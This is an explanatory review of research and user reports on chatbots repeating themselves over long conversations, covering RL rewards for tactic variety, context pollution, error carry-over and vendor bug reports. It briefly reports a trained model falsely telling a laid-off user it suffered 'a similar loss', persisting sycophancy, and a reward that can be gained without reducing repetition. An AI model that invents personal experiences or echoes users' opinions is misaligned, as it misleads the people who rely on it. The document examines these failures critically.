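Zhan and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train the two Qwen3 models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. For each point in a conversation, the model wrote eight possible replies, and a separate reward model scored their quality. The reward model had been trained on more than 36,000 comparisons between counselling replies. The reward shrank for replies of more than 200 tokens, to keep the models from earning higher scores just by writing more.

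In one version of the training, a reply could also earn a reward for differing from the previous one. This reward uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of proportions is from another. If P(k) is tactic k's share of all the tactic labels in the previous reply and Q(k) is its share in the new one, the divergence is

$$D(Q\,\|\,P)=\sum_{k=1}^{10}Q(k)\,\log\frac{Q(k)}{P(k)}$$

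The divergence is zero when the two replies have the same mix of tactics, and grows when the new reply relies on tactics that were rare or absent in the previous one. A tactic missing from the previous reply would cause division by zero, so Zhan and colleagues add 0.1 to the count of every tactic before calculating the shares. They also cap the divergence at 5.

Suppose the chatbot's last reply consisted of two sentences of advice. After adding 0.1 to each count, advice has a share of 2.1/3, or 0.7, and each of the other nine tactics has a share of about 0.03. Three possible next replies would give these results:

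| Next reply | KL divergence | Advice repeated? |
|---|---|---|
| Two sentences of advice | 0 | Yes |
| One sentence of advice and one question | 0.64 | Yes |
| Two questions | 2.03 | No |

In the middle row, a reply that keeps the advice but adds a question earns some reward, although stickiness counts the advice as repeated. A model can therefore earn more reward without becoming less sticky.

The reward also compares each reply only with the one before it. A chatbot that alternated between advice and questions could score 2.03 every time. Since the labels don't distinguish new advice from old, two sentences of new advice would get no reward here.

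### Results on Qwen3

The test used the 50 conversations with human supporters. Wherever a supporter had replied, the model wrote its own reply. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b rated every reply on six aspects of empathy, such as validating emotions and avoiding unsolicited advice. Its ratings agreed with human experts' ratings about as well as the experts agreed with each other. In the table, the chance level is the number of tactics per reply divided by ten, as calculated above.

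| | Tactics per reply | Chance level | Stickiness | Empathy (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human supporters | 1.97 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 2.90 |
| **1.7 billion parameters** | | | | |
| Ordinary prompt | 4.49 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 3.60 |
| Prompt with a record of tactics used | 3.63 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 3.89 |
| Quality reward | 6.43 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 4.42 |
| Quality reward and KL reward | 5.04 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 4.54 |
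| **4 billion parameters** | | | | |
| Ordinary prompt | 4.65 | 0.47 | 0.57 | 3.75 |
| Prompt with a record of tactics used | 4.54 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 3.78 |
| Quality reward | 6.58 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 4.62 |
| Quality reward and KL reward | 4.67 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 4.67 |

Rewarding the quality of each reply raised stickiness from 0.51 to 0.65 in the smaller model and from 0.57 to 0.67 in the larger one. The trained models repeated more tactics because they used roughly two more in each reply, and their replies ran to about 200 words. Their stickiness is almost exactly what chance would produce with that many tactics per reply, so the increase isn't good evidence that training for good single replies makes a conversation more repetitive.

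The KL reward had a clearer effect on the larger model. That model's stickiness fell from 0.57 to 0.42, below the chance level, although it used about as many tactics per reply as before training. The smaller model's stickiness was the same as before training (0.51) but lower than with the quality reward alone, so the KL reward probably helped by offsetting the increase in stickiness that came with longer replies.

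Prompting did at least as well on this measure without any training. Zhan and colleagues described the ten tactics in the prompt, listed those that each earlier reply had used, and told the model to prefer the others. Stickiness fell to 0.40 in both models. To do this in a chat app, a developer would need a program to label the tactics in each reply. A user could ask the chatbot to reply with a question instead of more advice, though the study didn't test this.

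The prompt improved empathy much less, particularly in the larger model, where the score hardly changed. Most of the improvement from training came from the quality reward, which raised the larger model's score from 3.75 to 4.62. Adding the KL reward raised it to 4.67. Zhan and colleagues report an average gain of 25.3%, but this compares the fully trained models with the ordinary prompt, so greater variety accounts for only a small part of it.

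Some other ways to encourage variety worked less well. When models were rewarded for using many different tactics within one reply, they used almost nine of the ten tactics per reply, and stickiness was 0.86. They also scored lower on empathy than with no training and shifted the focus to themselves much more often. A reward for varied tokens left stickiness at 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.57 in the larger one. Verbalized sampling, in which the model generates several replies with probabilities, lowered stickiness to about 0.4 with an ordinary prompt, but the replies were shorter and less empathic.

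### A model that never followed its own replies

In these tests, the model never saw its own earlier replies. At each turn, the context contained the original conversation, including everything the human supporter had written. Zhan and colleagues did this because the user's next message answered the supporter's reply and might not have made sense after a different one.

Stickiness therefore means something different in the Qwen3 results. Examples in the paper's appendix indicate that the researchers compared each model reply with the human supporter's previous one. In one conversation, the human had just given advice and information about finding a therapist. The smaller model's next reply, written with the ordinary prompt, gave advice but no information, and its stickiness was 0.50. In another, the human had just asked about hobbies. The larger model suggested turning gardening into a new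 career and asked nothing, so its stickiness was zero.

A model that gave advice at every turn could therefore score zero throughout if the human supporter only asked questions. The Qwen3 results show how much the models' tactics overlapped with a human's, so they provide little direct evidence of how often the models would repeat themselves. The figures for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 don't have this problem because those models were continuing their own conversations.

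The training conversations, unlike the test, contained replies by older chatbots. These replies were heavy on advice and information, so a model could have earned much of the KL reward simply by giving less advice in general. The larger model did give less unsolicited advice, with a rating of 1.11 out of 5 when the KL reward was added, compared with 1.73 with the quality reward alone. This may well be an improvement for users, but it would not necessarily make the model more varied over a long conversation.

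Transcripts on the project page show that repetition can persist after the training. A user writes about feeling detached, then about being stuck in a loop, and then about carrying a weight. The model trained for variety opens all three replies with "Your words feel heavy" and then paraphrases and validates what the user said. It can't have copied the opening from an earlier reply, because none of its replies were in the context. In a normal chat they would be, and the experiment can't show whether the model would then repeat the phrase more, through self-reinforcement, or avoid it.

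The training can also reward a change of tactic that makes the reply worse. Self-disclosure is one of the ten tactics, so using it for the first time counts as a change. In another transcript, the trained model tells a user who has just been laid off that it went through "a similar loss" a few years ago, which is untrue of any language model.

The program that labels tactics adds some uncertainty to all these comparisons. It counted a human supporter's "Do you wanna talk about what happened?" as a question but gave no label to a model's "Would you like to talk more about what's been on your mind?" If it often missed such invitations, the figures understate how many questions the models asked.

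### Popular replies and willingness to return

People can like formulaic replies when they judge them one at a time. In the study of responses to Reddit posts, readers gave the three models average empathy ratings of 4.14 to 4.20, and the human writers 3.71. The researchers suggest that the models have learned a template that people like, but they didn't test whether the template caused the higher ratings. Other qualities of the text could also explain them. The researchers expect readers to notice the pattern only after several exchanges, but each rating in the study covered a single response.

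The human supporters in Zhan and colleagues' conversations had the lowest stickiness and also the lowest empathy score, 2.90. Some of their replies were poor. One supporter told the user who felt detached to turn to Jesus Christ. Another answered a user who had missed a promotion with three questions in a row, the last about the race of the person who got the job. Low stickiness is not enough to make someone a good supporter, and the second supporter wasn't varied either.

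Zhan and colleagues examined whether repetition matters to users by analysing the 69 chatbot conversations whose users completed a questionnaire afterwards. Users rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed with statements such as "I would use this AI agent again". The researchers calculated rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1 and measure whether conversations that rank high on one scale also tend to rank high, or low, on another.

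| Users' rating | Correlation with stickiness | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Would use the chatbot again | −0.287 | 0.017 |
| Felt engaged | −0.177 | 0.146 |
| Had a positive interaction | −0.172 | 0.157 |
| Completed the task successfully | −0.155 | 0.204 |

Users were less willing to return when the chatbot repeated its tactics more. The correlation is modest (p = 0.017). If there were no connection, a correlation at least this strong would arise in about one in sixty samples. The other three correlations point in the same direction but could easily be due to chance.

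Zhan and colleagues also tested whether the four ratings correlated with the number of new tactics per reply, which brought the total to eight tests. None of these four additional correlations was statistically significant. If there were no real correlations, eight independent tests would produce at least one p-value of 0.017 or lower about 13% of the time. These tests are not independent, because the ratings come from the same people, so that figure is only a rough guide to how cautiously to read the one significant result.

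Zhan and colleagues conclude that repeated tactics have a measurable negative effect on users' willingness to return, but a correlation can't establish that. Longer replies tend to repeat tactics more, so users may have disliked the length rather than the repetition. The influence could also run the other way, if dissatisfied users keep restating the same problem and so get the same kind of reply. And users who agree with a statement about using the chatbot again may still never come back. To test whether repetition itself has an effect, researchers could randomly assign users to one of two chatbots whose replies are equally long and equally good but differ in how often they repeat a tactic.

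## Old replies carried into new ones: GPT-5.2 on real conversations

The Qwen3 models in Zhan and colleagues' experiment never received their own earlier replies, so the experiment could not show how old replies affect new ones. Huang and colleagues tested this on real conversations by shortening or removing the old replies. Their results bear on why a chatbot might get worse as a conversation goes on. The cause may be the amount of text in the context or what that text contains. Any cut would help if the amount is the problem, but if the content is, a cut would help only if it removed the text causing the problem.

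### Five versions of the same conversation

Huang and colleagues sampled 350 conversations from two public collections, WildChat and ShareLM, in which people talked to ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude about subjects such as programming, mathematics and creative writing. The conversations were fairly short, with five to ten exchanges each. Four models then wrote their own replies to every user message after the first. Three were open models with 4 to 20 billion parameters, and the fourth was GPT-5.2, a leading OpenAI model from 2025.

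Each model answered with five versions of the conversation in its context, one at a time, ranging from the full text to nothing. GPT-5 compared each reply based on a reduced version with the reply based on the full text, judging which was better overall and which stayed closer to the topic. The table shows how many of the four models did at least about as well with the reduced version as with the full text.

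| What the model read besides the latest message | Quality | Keeping to the topic |
|---|---|---|
| All user messages and a one-sentence summary of each reply | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| The previous user message and the reply to it | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| All user messages but no replies | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Nothing | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

Old replies are useful, but models rarely need all of them in full. Summaries often led to better answers than the complete text while using about an eighth of the context. One reason is that 36.4% of the later user messages were new requests that made sense on their own. Many of the others referred only to the latest exchange or gave enough detail for the model to start over.

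With summaries, the median reply also became about 25% shorter. Huang and colleagues attribute this to less rehashing, because models that had their old replies in full often repeated the same material. In one conversation, a user was learning about RMSProp, a method for training neural networks that makes smaller changes where recent changes have been large. The user asked why this helps, and then whether it would slow training while the network was still far from the right solution. With the full history, the next reply listed eight general benefits of the method, six of which answered the earlier question again. With summaries, the reply was a third as long and most of it dealt with the new question.

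The example is better evidence of rehashing than the 25% average, which measures length. A reply can get shorter without becoming less repetitive, and a model whose context contains only one-sentence replies may also imitate their length.

### How often GPT-5.2 carried something over

Huang and colleagues use the term "context pollution" for when a model wrongly carries errors, content or style from its earlier replies into later ones. To estimate how common this is, they had Claude Haiku 4.5 check 729 replies that GPT-5.2 had written in 150 of the WildChat conversations. Claude flagged 104 replies (14.3%), spread across 59 conversations (39.3%).

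| Category | Flagged replies | Share of all replies | What returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent override | 39 | 5.3% | The content or approach of an old reply, despite a new instruction |
| Code carryover | 30 | 4.1% | Faulty code, or the syntax of a programming language the user has dropped |
| Factual hallucination carryover | 27 | 3.7% | A false statement |
| Reasoning trace carryover | 6 | 0.8% | A long-winded pattern of reasoning or style |
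| Formula carryover | 1 | 0.1% | A formula that is wrong or doesn't fit the new question |

The categories add up to 103, one fewer than the reported total.

In every category counted in the 14.3%, something from earlier comes back, but it may be a single detail in an otherwise new reply, so the figure is not the rate at which GPT-5.2 repeated itself. Intent override is the category closest to a recycled suggestion, and even there the model may just have misread the request. In one case, a user moved a story to a new place and the model confused that place with an earlier one.

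The figure also leaves out some repetition, because Claude was instructed to flag only what was clearly harmful or incorrect. The sleep tips from the invented conversation would probably count as intent override, since the user had asked for a different method, but a sensible reminder to see a doctor, repeated at the end of every reply, would probably not be flagged.

Some of the published examples clearly show repetition. When a user asked Qwen3-4B how to call one Python function inside another, it wrote a tutorial. The user then wrote "Reflect on your response", and the model wrote a second tutorial on the same subject. In a conversation about recipe software, the same model's reasoning contained about 30 items beginning with "Also" in the first turn and more than 50 in the third. This resembles self-reinforcement, except that the model repeated a pattern instead of a sentence.

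GPT-5.2 also repeated a mistake after a correction. While helping a user draw charts with Vico, a library for Android apps, it wrote code that imported components from paths that do not exist. The user objected and supplied a correct example. GPT-5.2 agreed and changed the function names, but kept the wrong import paths. When the old reply was removed from its context, it wrote the correct paths.

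Flagged replies tended to occur in the same conversations. At least one appeared in 39% of conversations, whereas about half would have had one if the flagged replies had been spread at random. We would expect this if a mistake stays in the context and can affect every later reply.

GPT-4 models wrote the old replies in this test, which came from the logs. GPT-5.2 probably makes fewer mistakes than those models, so its own conversations may contain fewer errors to carry over. But it may also rely more on errors it made itself, as Gemma relied more on its own answers than on planted ones in the experiments by Kumaran and colleagues.

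Huang and colleagues also ran a version of their main comparison that fed each model's own replies back into the context. GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-4B still gave better answers with those replies in the context, while the other two models did better without them.

### The Jaccard setting

The paper's main example of context pollution shows how hard it is to decide whether carrying something over does harm. UMAP and t-SNE both draw complicated data as a flat map with similar items close together. A user asked for a function that drew such a map with UMAP, and the code in the reply measured similarity by the Jaccard distance, which compares items by the labels they share. Later the user wrote "Use TSNE instead". GPT-5.2 kept the Jaccard setting when the old code was in its context, but used t-SNE's standard settings when it wasn't.

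An AI judge gave the reply 3 points for quality and gave 8 to the one written without the old code. Huang and colleagues call the Jaccard setting a bug because they believe it is incompatible with t-SNE in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library. However, according to scikit-learn's reference page *TSNE*, the function accepts any distance measure that the pdist function in the SciPy library accepts, and SciPy's page *pdist* lists Jaccard. Jaccard may even have been the better choice, since comments in the code indicate that the data consisted of yes-or-no labels.

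The reply with the higher score sets the number of steps with `n_iter`, which scikit-learn renamed `max_iter` in version 1.5, so its code should fail on a current installation. The reply with the Jaccard setting uses the new name.

GPT-5.2 carried a detail over from one method to the other, but the detail may have been useful. The same could be true of some of the 104 flagged replies. The researchers reviewed a sample of them by hand, and Claude's average confidence in the three largest categories was only about 0.75 out of 1.

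### Filler in place of old replies

To test whether any long text would have the same effect, Huang and colleagues took the 96 flagged replies in the three largest categories and replaced the old replies that came before them with filler of the same length. The filler was random Python code for code carryover and text from random Wikipedia articles for the other two categories. They left the user's messages unchanged. GPT-5.2 answered again, and Claude found no context pollution in any of the 96 new replies. One of them contained an apology for the "unrelated garbage text" in the earlier replies.

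Huang and colleagues conclude that the errors came more from the content of the old replies than from the length of the context. The test does show that length alone did not produce these cases. But it could hardly have come out differently, because replacing the old replies with filler also removed the false statements in them, and a model cannot carry over a statement that is no longer in its context.

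The test also covered only replies that Claude had flagged. GPT-5.2 words its replies differently each time, so some of the 96 would probably not have been flagged on a second attempt, even with the original history. The drop from 96 to zero may therefore overstate the filler's effect. Rerunning the other 625 replies would have shown whether filler causes problems of its own.

The test also cannot show whether a longer conversation makes carry-over worse. To find out, researchers would have to leave the faulty reply in place and vary the amount of unrelated text after it. More text might weaken the old reply's influence, or it might make the model fail to apply the user's correction.

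### Same length, different content

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) separates the two causes more cleanly by keeping the length fixed and changing only the content. The researchers used a simple adding task, with a list of words in the context and a number for each word. In every turn, the model received one word, looked up that word's number and added it to a running total. The researchers then rewrote the history so that a chosen share of the earlier totals was wrong, and measured accuracy in turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if the model had added the new number properly to the previous total, even when that total was wrong.

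Both the length of the history and the errors in it lowered accuracy. With an error-free history, the smaller models were less accurate in turn 100 than at the start, which suggests that length had an effect. At the same length, accuracy fell further as the share of errors in the history rose. Very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were almost perfect with an error-free history but did worse when it contained mistakes, so over 100 short turns, content affected them much more than length.

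Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were unaffected, even when every earlier total was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning had taught them to solve the task instead of continuing the pattern. Another possible reason is that the software removed their earlier reasoning from the context, so they approached each turn afresh.

This doesn't mean that reasoning prevents carry-over in general, because GPT-5.2 also reasoned before answering in the tests on real conversations. The adding task also measures only whether a step is right, so a new mistake counts the same as an old one.

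### Habits that persist from one reply to the next

In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) studied kinds of behaviour instead of individual errors. They simulated conversations in which a model answered a series of questions, and recorded whether each reply contained a wrong answer, a refusal, or sycophancy, which means going along with the user's opinion.

They describe each conversation as a chain with two states, behaviour present (+) and behaviour absent (−). To measure persistence, they add up the probabilities of staying in each state:

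$$P(+\mid +)+P(-\mid -)=1+\big[P(+\mid +)-P(+\mid -)\big]$$

If the previous reply makes no difference, the two probabilities in square brackets are equal and the sum is 1. The amount above 1 is how much more likely the behaviour is after a reply that contained it than after one that didn't. On the quiz questions in TriviaQA, for example, the open models gave a wrong answer 44% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% of the time after a right one, so the sum is 1.12.

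The three open models averaged 1.31 over all six sets of questions. The table's Llama column comes from a stricter test, which compared replies to the same question after different previous replies.

| Behaviour and questions | Three open models | Llama 3.1, same question | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers, Natural Questions | 1.13 | 1.03 | 1.14 | 1.10 |
| Wrong answers, TriviaQA | 1.12 | 1.03 | 1.02 | 1.04 |
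| Refusal, SORRY-Bench | 1.57 | 1.17 | – | – |
| Refusal, Do-Not-Answer | 1.59 | 1.05 | – | – |
| Sycophancy, user suggests the right answer | 1.33 | 1.20 | 1.23 | 1.40 |
| Sycophancy, user suggests a wrong answer | 1.14 | 1.13 | 1.05 | 0.99 |

Refusals seem to persist most, but the design of the main test inflates this result. Simhi and colleagues put similar questions next to each other to make the conversations coherent. A model that refuses to explain how to make one weapon will probably refuse the next question about weapons too, whatever it said before. When the researchers shuffled the questions, most of the persistence disappeared. They take this as a sign that earlier behavior carries over only while the topic stays the same, but shuffling also separates questions that call for the same kind of response.

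The stricter test avoids this problem. Its sums average about 1.10, so the previous reply had some influence, though much less than the main figures suggest. The test covered only one small model, and only questions to which that model had responded in both ways.

Simhi and colleagues also averaged the open models' internal activity over replies with a behaviour and over replies without it, then measured the angle between the two averages. Behaviours with a larger angle tended to persist more, with a rank correlation of 0.78. The researchers describe this as a geometric trap that holds a model in its current state. However, shuffling the questions removed most of the persistence but left the angles about the same, so a large angle is not enough to trap a model.

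### Getting lost within two messages

Conversations can also go wrong while they are still short. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues found in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) that models do much worse when a user reveals a task bit by bit. In one of their problems, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. Later messages add that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60 and that two melt every 15 minutes.

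Across 15 models and six kinds of task, performance was on average 39% lower when the task was split across several messages than when it came in one. When the same pieces of information arrived together as a list, the models kept about 95% of their single-message performance, so the wording of the pieces was not the main problem. In a follow-up test with GPT-4o and its smaller version, the decline appeared with only two messages. The study therefore provides little evidence about the effect of length, although people sometimes cite it to show that models get worse in long conversations.

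Laban and colleagues blame early guesses, because models often proposed a full solution before they had the necessary information and then built on it. In programming and mathematics tasks, scores averaged 30.9 when the first attempt came in the first fifth of the conversation, compared with 64.4 when it came in the last fifth. Answers also got longer as conversations went on, and in four kinds of task the final ones were 20 to 300% longer than answers to the same task given in a single message, apparently because the models kept adding to old attempts instead of starting again.

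Huang and colleagues tested this explanation by removing the old replies from 103 of the mathematics conversations, and accuracy partly recovered. In one problem, John cuts an 80-foot tree into logs and sells the planks. Qwen3-4B treated the tree as a cylinder ten inches wide and calculated its volume. The width should have cancelled out, but the model made a small error in the volume, carried it through four more turns, and arrived at $97.80 instead of $96. Without its old replies, it divided the length of the tree and got the right answer.

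The reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek R1 declined about as much as the others here, unlike the Qwen3 models in the adding task. This may be because a new condition in the snowball problem can change the whole solution, whereas adding one more number leaves the earlier work intact.

Lowering the temperature did not solve the problem either. With both the model and the simulated user at temperature 0, the gap between GPT-4o's best and worst attempts at the same task was still about 30 points out of 100. One different word early in a conversation can lead the model to a different guess, which then shapes the replies that follow.

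### What length adds

Length does have effects of its own. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) lists earlier experiments in which models did worse on the same task when the input was longer. These include *Context Rot*, a 2025 report from the company Chroma, and a study in which the extra text was only blank space. Carry-over of old mistakes cannot explain the blank-space result, because the added text contained none.

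These experiments measured how well models did a task, and a model can do badly without repeating itself. But length could plausibly cause repetition too. In one of Laban and colleagues' tasks, the user supplied new documents in each turn and the model updated a summary of all of them. By the eighth turn, 20% of its citations referred to documents from the latest message and only 8% to those from the second or third. A chatbot that makes similarly little use of the middle of a long conversation could miss a tip it gave there, or the user's complaint about it, and give the tip again.

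The real conversations in the tests by Huang and colleagues had at most ten exchanges, too few to show such an effect or to establish what happens after a hundred.

### Two models talking to each other

In an ordinary chat, the user keeps supplying something new. Maiti, Nimmagadda and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact*, removed the user and let two models answer each other 25 times each, starting from a single sentence. In 35 of 50 conversations, the models fell into repetition. One conversation that began with train stations at night ended with "I like to go to the local grocery store", followed by the pharmacy, the post office and the library. Each model read only the other's latest message, which had at most 50 tokens, so one repetitive message was enough to prompt another, and a long context cannot have caused the loops. Both were older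 models that weren't trained as assistants, so current chat models may behave differently.

### Shortening the context

If old replies cause much of the trouble, a developer can keep less of them. One-sentence summaries did best in the tests on real conversations, but the model has to write each summary and may leave out details that the user refers to later.

Summaries could make recycled suggestions more common. Suppose the software reduces the first reply in the sleep conversation to "The assistant gave three tips for falling asleep." The model's context then no longer includes the tips it should avoid repeating. In the experiments by Deng and colleagues, product ideas were more varied when the model's earlier ideas were in its context. To help prevent repeats, a summary would have to name the phone, the cool bedroom and the slow breathing, but could leave out the rest. Huang and colleagues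 suggest keeping short summaries in the context and loading a full reply only when the user refers to it.

They also built a program that decides before each reply whether to include the old ones. It calculates a score for turn i:

$$S_i=\hat P_i-\lambda\,\frac{l_i}{\bar l}$$

Here P̂ is the estimated probability that the full history will lead to a better reply, l is the length of the old replies so far, and l̄ is the average of l over all turns. The number λ sets how much weight the program gives to keeping the input short. If the score reaches a chosen threshold, the model receives its old replies along with the user's messages; otherwise it receives only the user's messages.

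With this program, GPT-5.2 kept more than 99% of its performance while using 87% of the tokens, a modest saving. The program was not very good at predicting when old replies would help, scoring 0.61 on a standard measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect. It had learned from judgements of overall quality, so it does not target repetition specifically.

Another option is to repeat what the user has said. The table shows GPT-4o's average score on four kinds of task in the study by Laban and colleagues.

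| How the user's information reached GPT-4o | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Bit by bit | 59.1 |
| Bit by bit, with all earlier information repeated in each message | 65.3 |
| Bit by bit, with everything repeated in one last message | 76.6 |
| All in one message | 93.0 |

Repeating everything at the end worked better than repeating it each time, but software cannot predict which message will be the last. Neither method worked nearly as well as a single complete message, probably because the old guesses were still in the context.

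Starting a new chat removes the old replies. Laban and colleagues suggest that users who are stuck ask the model, "Please consolidate everything I've told you so far," and paste the result into a new conversation. This takes some effort, and the user should first check that the text contains what they have said, without the model's guesses. Someone who wants new ideas should add a list of the old ones, because the new chat doesn't include them.

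One WildChat user tried something similar with GPT-4. They were working on a genetic algorithm, a program that improves a group of candidate solutions over many generations. The group should have stayed at ten, but after GPT-4's first correction it shrank to two. The next correction produced eight, and the one after that produced two again. The user gave up and asked for a text, including the code, to paste into a new chat. The new chat would have started with the faulty code in its context.

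## Complaints about Gemini 3 Pro and other assistants, and how common repetition is

Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, and within weeks users were reporting that it repeated old answers. In a thread on Google's developer forum titled *Gemini 3.0 Pro is ignoring my current prompts and repeating old answers*, a user of AI Studio, Google's website for trying out its models, described the problem. Once a chat got a bit long, the model would ignore the latest message and repeat, word for word, an answer from much earlier on a topic they had finished discussing. The user reported the same problem in the Gemini app, which they paid for.

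The post got 16 likes. By 25 December 2025 the thread had 19 replies and 1,261 views, according to a list of related topics beside another thread, *Gemini 3 significantly worse thant 2.5 Pro at long context* (2025). At least five replies reported the same or a similar problem. One user asked a new question and got a correct answer followed by a word-for-word copy of the previous answer. Another had seen repeated answers since Gemini 2.5, sometimes after only ten short messages, and found them worst with Nano Banana, Google's image generator.

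Users suggested trimming or summarising old messages, or doing the early planning in a Gem, a version of Gemini with the user's own instructions. One asked for a time stamp every five replies. The same user had downloaded their data from Google, found more than 30 media files that the chat window didn't show, and believed Gemini was processing them with every prompt. Nobody compared the same conversation with and without one of these workarounds. One user said new chats soon lost track too.

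No one who replied said they worked for Google. In a related thread about Gemini 3 forgetting earlier material, *New Model Levels (Fast/Thinking/Pro) Continue to Be a Problem*, someone who appeared to represent Google asked for steps to reproduce the problem. One user answered that a long conversation or a 40-page document was enough. The apparent representative later wrote that the team had been unable to reproduce the problem.

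### An explanation from Gemini itself

One user replying in the first thread blamed the repetition on conversations that exceed the model's effective token limit, but a chat of ten short messages is unlikely to exceed it. The user who started the other thread blamed temperature in its title.

A third user asked Gemini about the behaviour and then called it "by design". According to Gemini's reply, its "Thinking" mode may remove or summarise earlier turns to save time, while a slower mode reads the whole conversation. The user concluded that Google had cut the model's memory because it was short of computing power.

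Gemini's answer is weak evidence because a language model cannot inspect the software that prepares its input. It can only draw on its training, its context and any web pages it looks up. Part of the answer began "User feedback indicates", so Gemini may have been summarising complaints much like the ones in the thread. The theory also explains forgetting better than word-for-word repetition, because a model can't copy an old answer that is no longer in its context.

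### A coding assistant told to stop repeating itself

*Repeated-response failure in Cursor assistant conversation*, a report from March 2026, offers more evidence because the company looked up the request. In it, a programmer describes a chat with the model Codex in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant. The assistant gave substantially the same answer up to ten times, with minor rewording, although the programmer kept asking for something different and told it to stop repeating itself. Sometimes it added a small point about the new question at the end.

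Cursor's staff replied that the model had received and answered every message without errors. They said language models can get stuck repeating themselves in long conversations, and that this one had 33 messages. The programmer objected that the chat was new and had fewer than 20 entries, and that other chats with more than a hundred had never gone wrong this way. Both counts could be right if the programmer counted only user messages, since 33 messages is about 17 from the user and 16 replies. Cursor then conceded that a loop in such a short chat was not normal.

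If Cursor is right about the requests, an outdated prompt did not cause this case. The small additions at the end of some replies also suggest this, since the model could hardly have written them without the new question. An outdated prompt also seems unlikely in the Gemini user's case, because Gemini answered the new question correctly before repeating its old answer.

Cursor advised the programmer to start a new chat or switch models. It also advised against telling the model to stop repeating itself, saying that messages about the repetition can reinforce it, but gave no data for that claim. In Gumaan's experiments with very small models, the text of a failed attempt mattered more than the message that followed it. That supports starting a new chat more than it supports not mentioning the repetition. The programmer had asked for software that detects repetition and forces a different approach,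 or a model that asks a question when the user says an answer is off target. Cursor passed these ideas to its team.

### Faults in the software around the model

Repetition can also come from the program that stores the conversation and sends it to the model. If that program sends an old message in place of the new one, even a model that is working properly will answer the old question again. A developer can check for this by reading the text of the request, but someone using a chat app usually can't.

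Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* documents such a fault in Claude Code, its assistant for programmers. Claude reasons before it acts, and the software normally keeps this reasoning in the conversation so that the reasons for earlier edits stay available to the model. On 26 March 2026, Anthropic introduced a change meant to save users money when they resumed a session after more than an hour. The software was supposed to clear the old reasoning once, but a bug made it do so at every turn for the rest of the session, which made Claude seem "forgetful and repetitive".

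The fault affected Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 until Anthropic fixed it on 10 April. It shows that deleting old text can cause repetition as well as reduce it. Huang and colleagues found less rehashing when they cut old replies down to summaries, but Claude Code deleted the reasoning that recorded what the model had been doing and why.

Anthropic had trouble finding the bug, which had passed code reviews and automated tests. It occurred only in sessions that had been idle, and an unrelated change to how the program displayed reasoning hid it in most of the sessions where staff might have noticed it. Two other changes made Claude Code worse in the same weeks, each for a different group of users, so the complaints looked like signs of a general decline. If a company can't reproduce a problem, as in the Gemini thread, that therefore isn't good evidence that users imagined it.

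Sometimes a setting causes the repetition. *Character repeats the same message regardless of input*, a thread on the forum of Convai, which makes AI characters for games, describes a character that gave the same message whatever the user said. A Convai employee explained that the character had never left the "welcome speech" section of its script, so it kept following that section's instructions. Switching off the script feature solved the problem on the company's website.

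Other reports don't establish the cause. In *Google AI studio*, David_Bock describes a coding agent that presented a plan and waited for approval. When the user approved it, the agent could no longer identify what the approval was for and could recall only the prompt that had started the project. The software may have been sending an outdated history, but the post doesn't include the request needed to check this.

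Cursor's explanations for looping by Gemini have varied with the case:

- In *Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes repeats itself forever*, a thread from 2025, a reply to the user's report blames the model itself and recommends new chats.
- In *Gemini 2.5 Issues*, Cursor describes a joint fix, for which it sent Google failing examples and Google found and corrected a fault.
- In *Gemini 3.0 is unusable*, written the day after the model's launch, it mentions problems at the provider and in its own integration.

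The word "bug" does not rule out the model as the cause either, because developers also use it for model behaviour. In 2025 Gemini wrote "I am a disgrace" more than 80 times in a row while failing at a programming task. According to the news article *Google Gemini struggles to write code*, Logan Kilpatrick, a product manager at Google, called this an "annoying infinite looping bug" that the company was working to fix. Gemini was repeating the same words within one reply, whereas users in the Gemini 3 Pro thread were getting whole answers from earlier turns.

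### Role-play and companion apps

People who chat with invented characters want a story that moves forward more than a correct answer, so repetition can spoil the activity. On 28 April 2026, Character.AI, one of the most popular apps for such chats, announced PipSqueak 2, a model that became the default for free accounts. PiunikaWeb (2026), a technology news site, reported that Reddit users complained of repetitive replies and of characters that just paraphrased what the user had written. One critical post got more than a thousand upvotes.

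Some users also complained that swipes, which replace a reply with a new attempt at the same turn, produced replies nearly identical to the old ones. If each attempt starts from the same context, without the rejected reply, this is closer to the sameness between separate chats than to repetition within one. But it still means that users can't escape a repetitive scene by swiping, which is the obvious thing to try.

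Character.AI responded with an experimental model, PipSqueak 2 Yap, intended to produce more dialogue and less narration. Eleven days after its first article, PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that users found the characters more engaging, but some still called them repetitive, and many wanted the older models back. The company had moved existing chats to the new model, so people could compare the two within the same story. If the repetition did begin with the switch, the length of the conversation can't be the whole explanation.

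We can't infer much about repetition in particular from the size of the backlash. 404 Media's *‘Lobotomized’* describes a feedback thread, opened by Character.AI staff, with 1,000 comments that were almost all negative. But users were angry about many things, including advertisements, usage limits, content filters and an overdramatic style.

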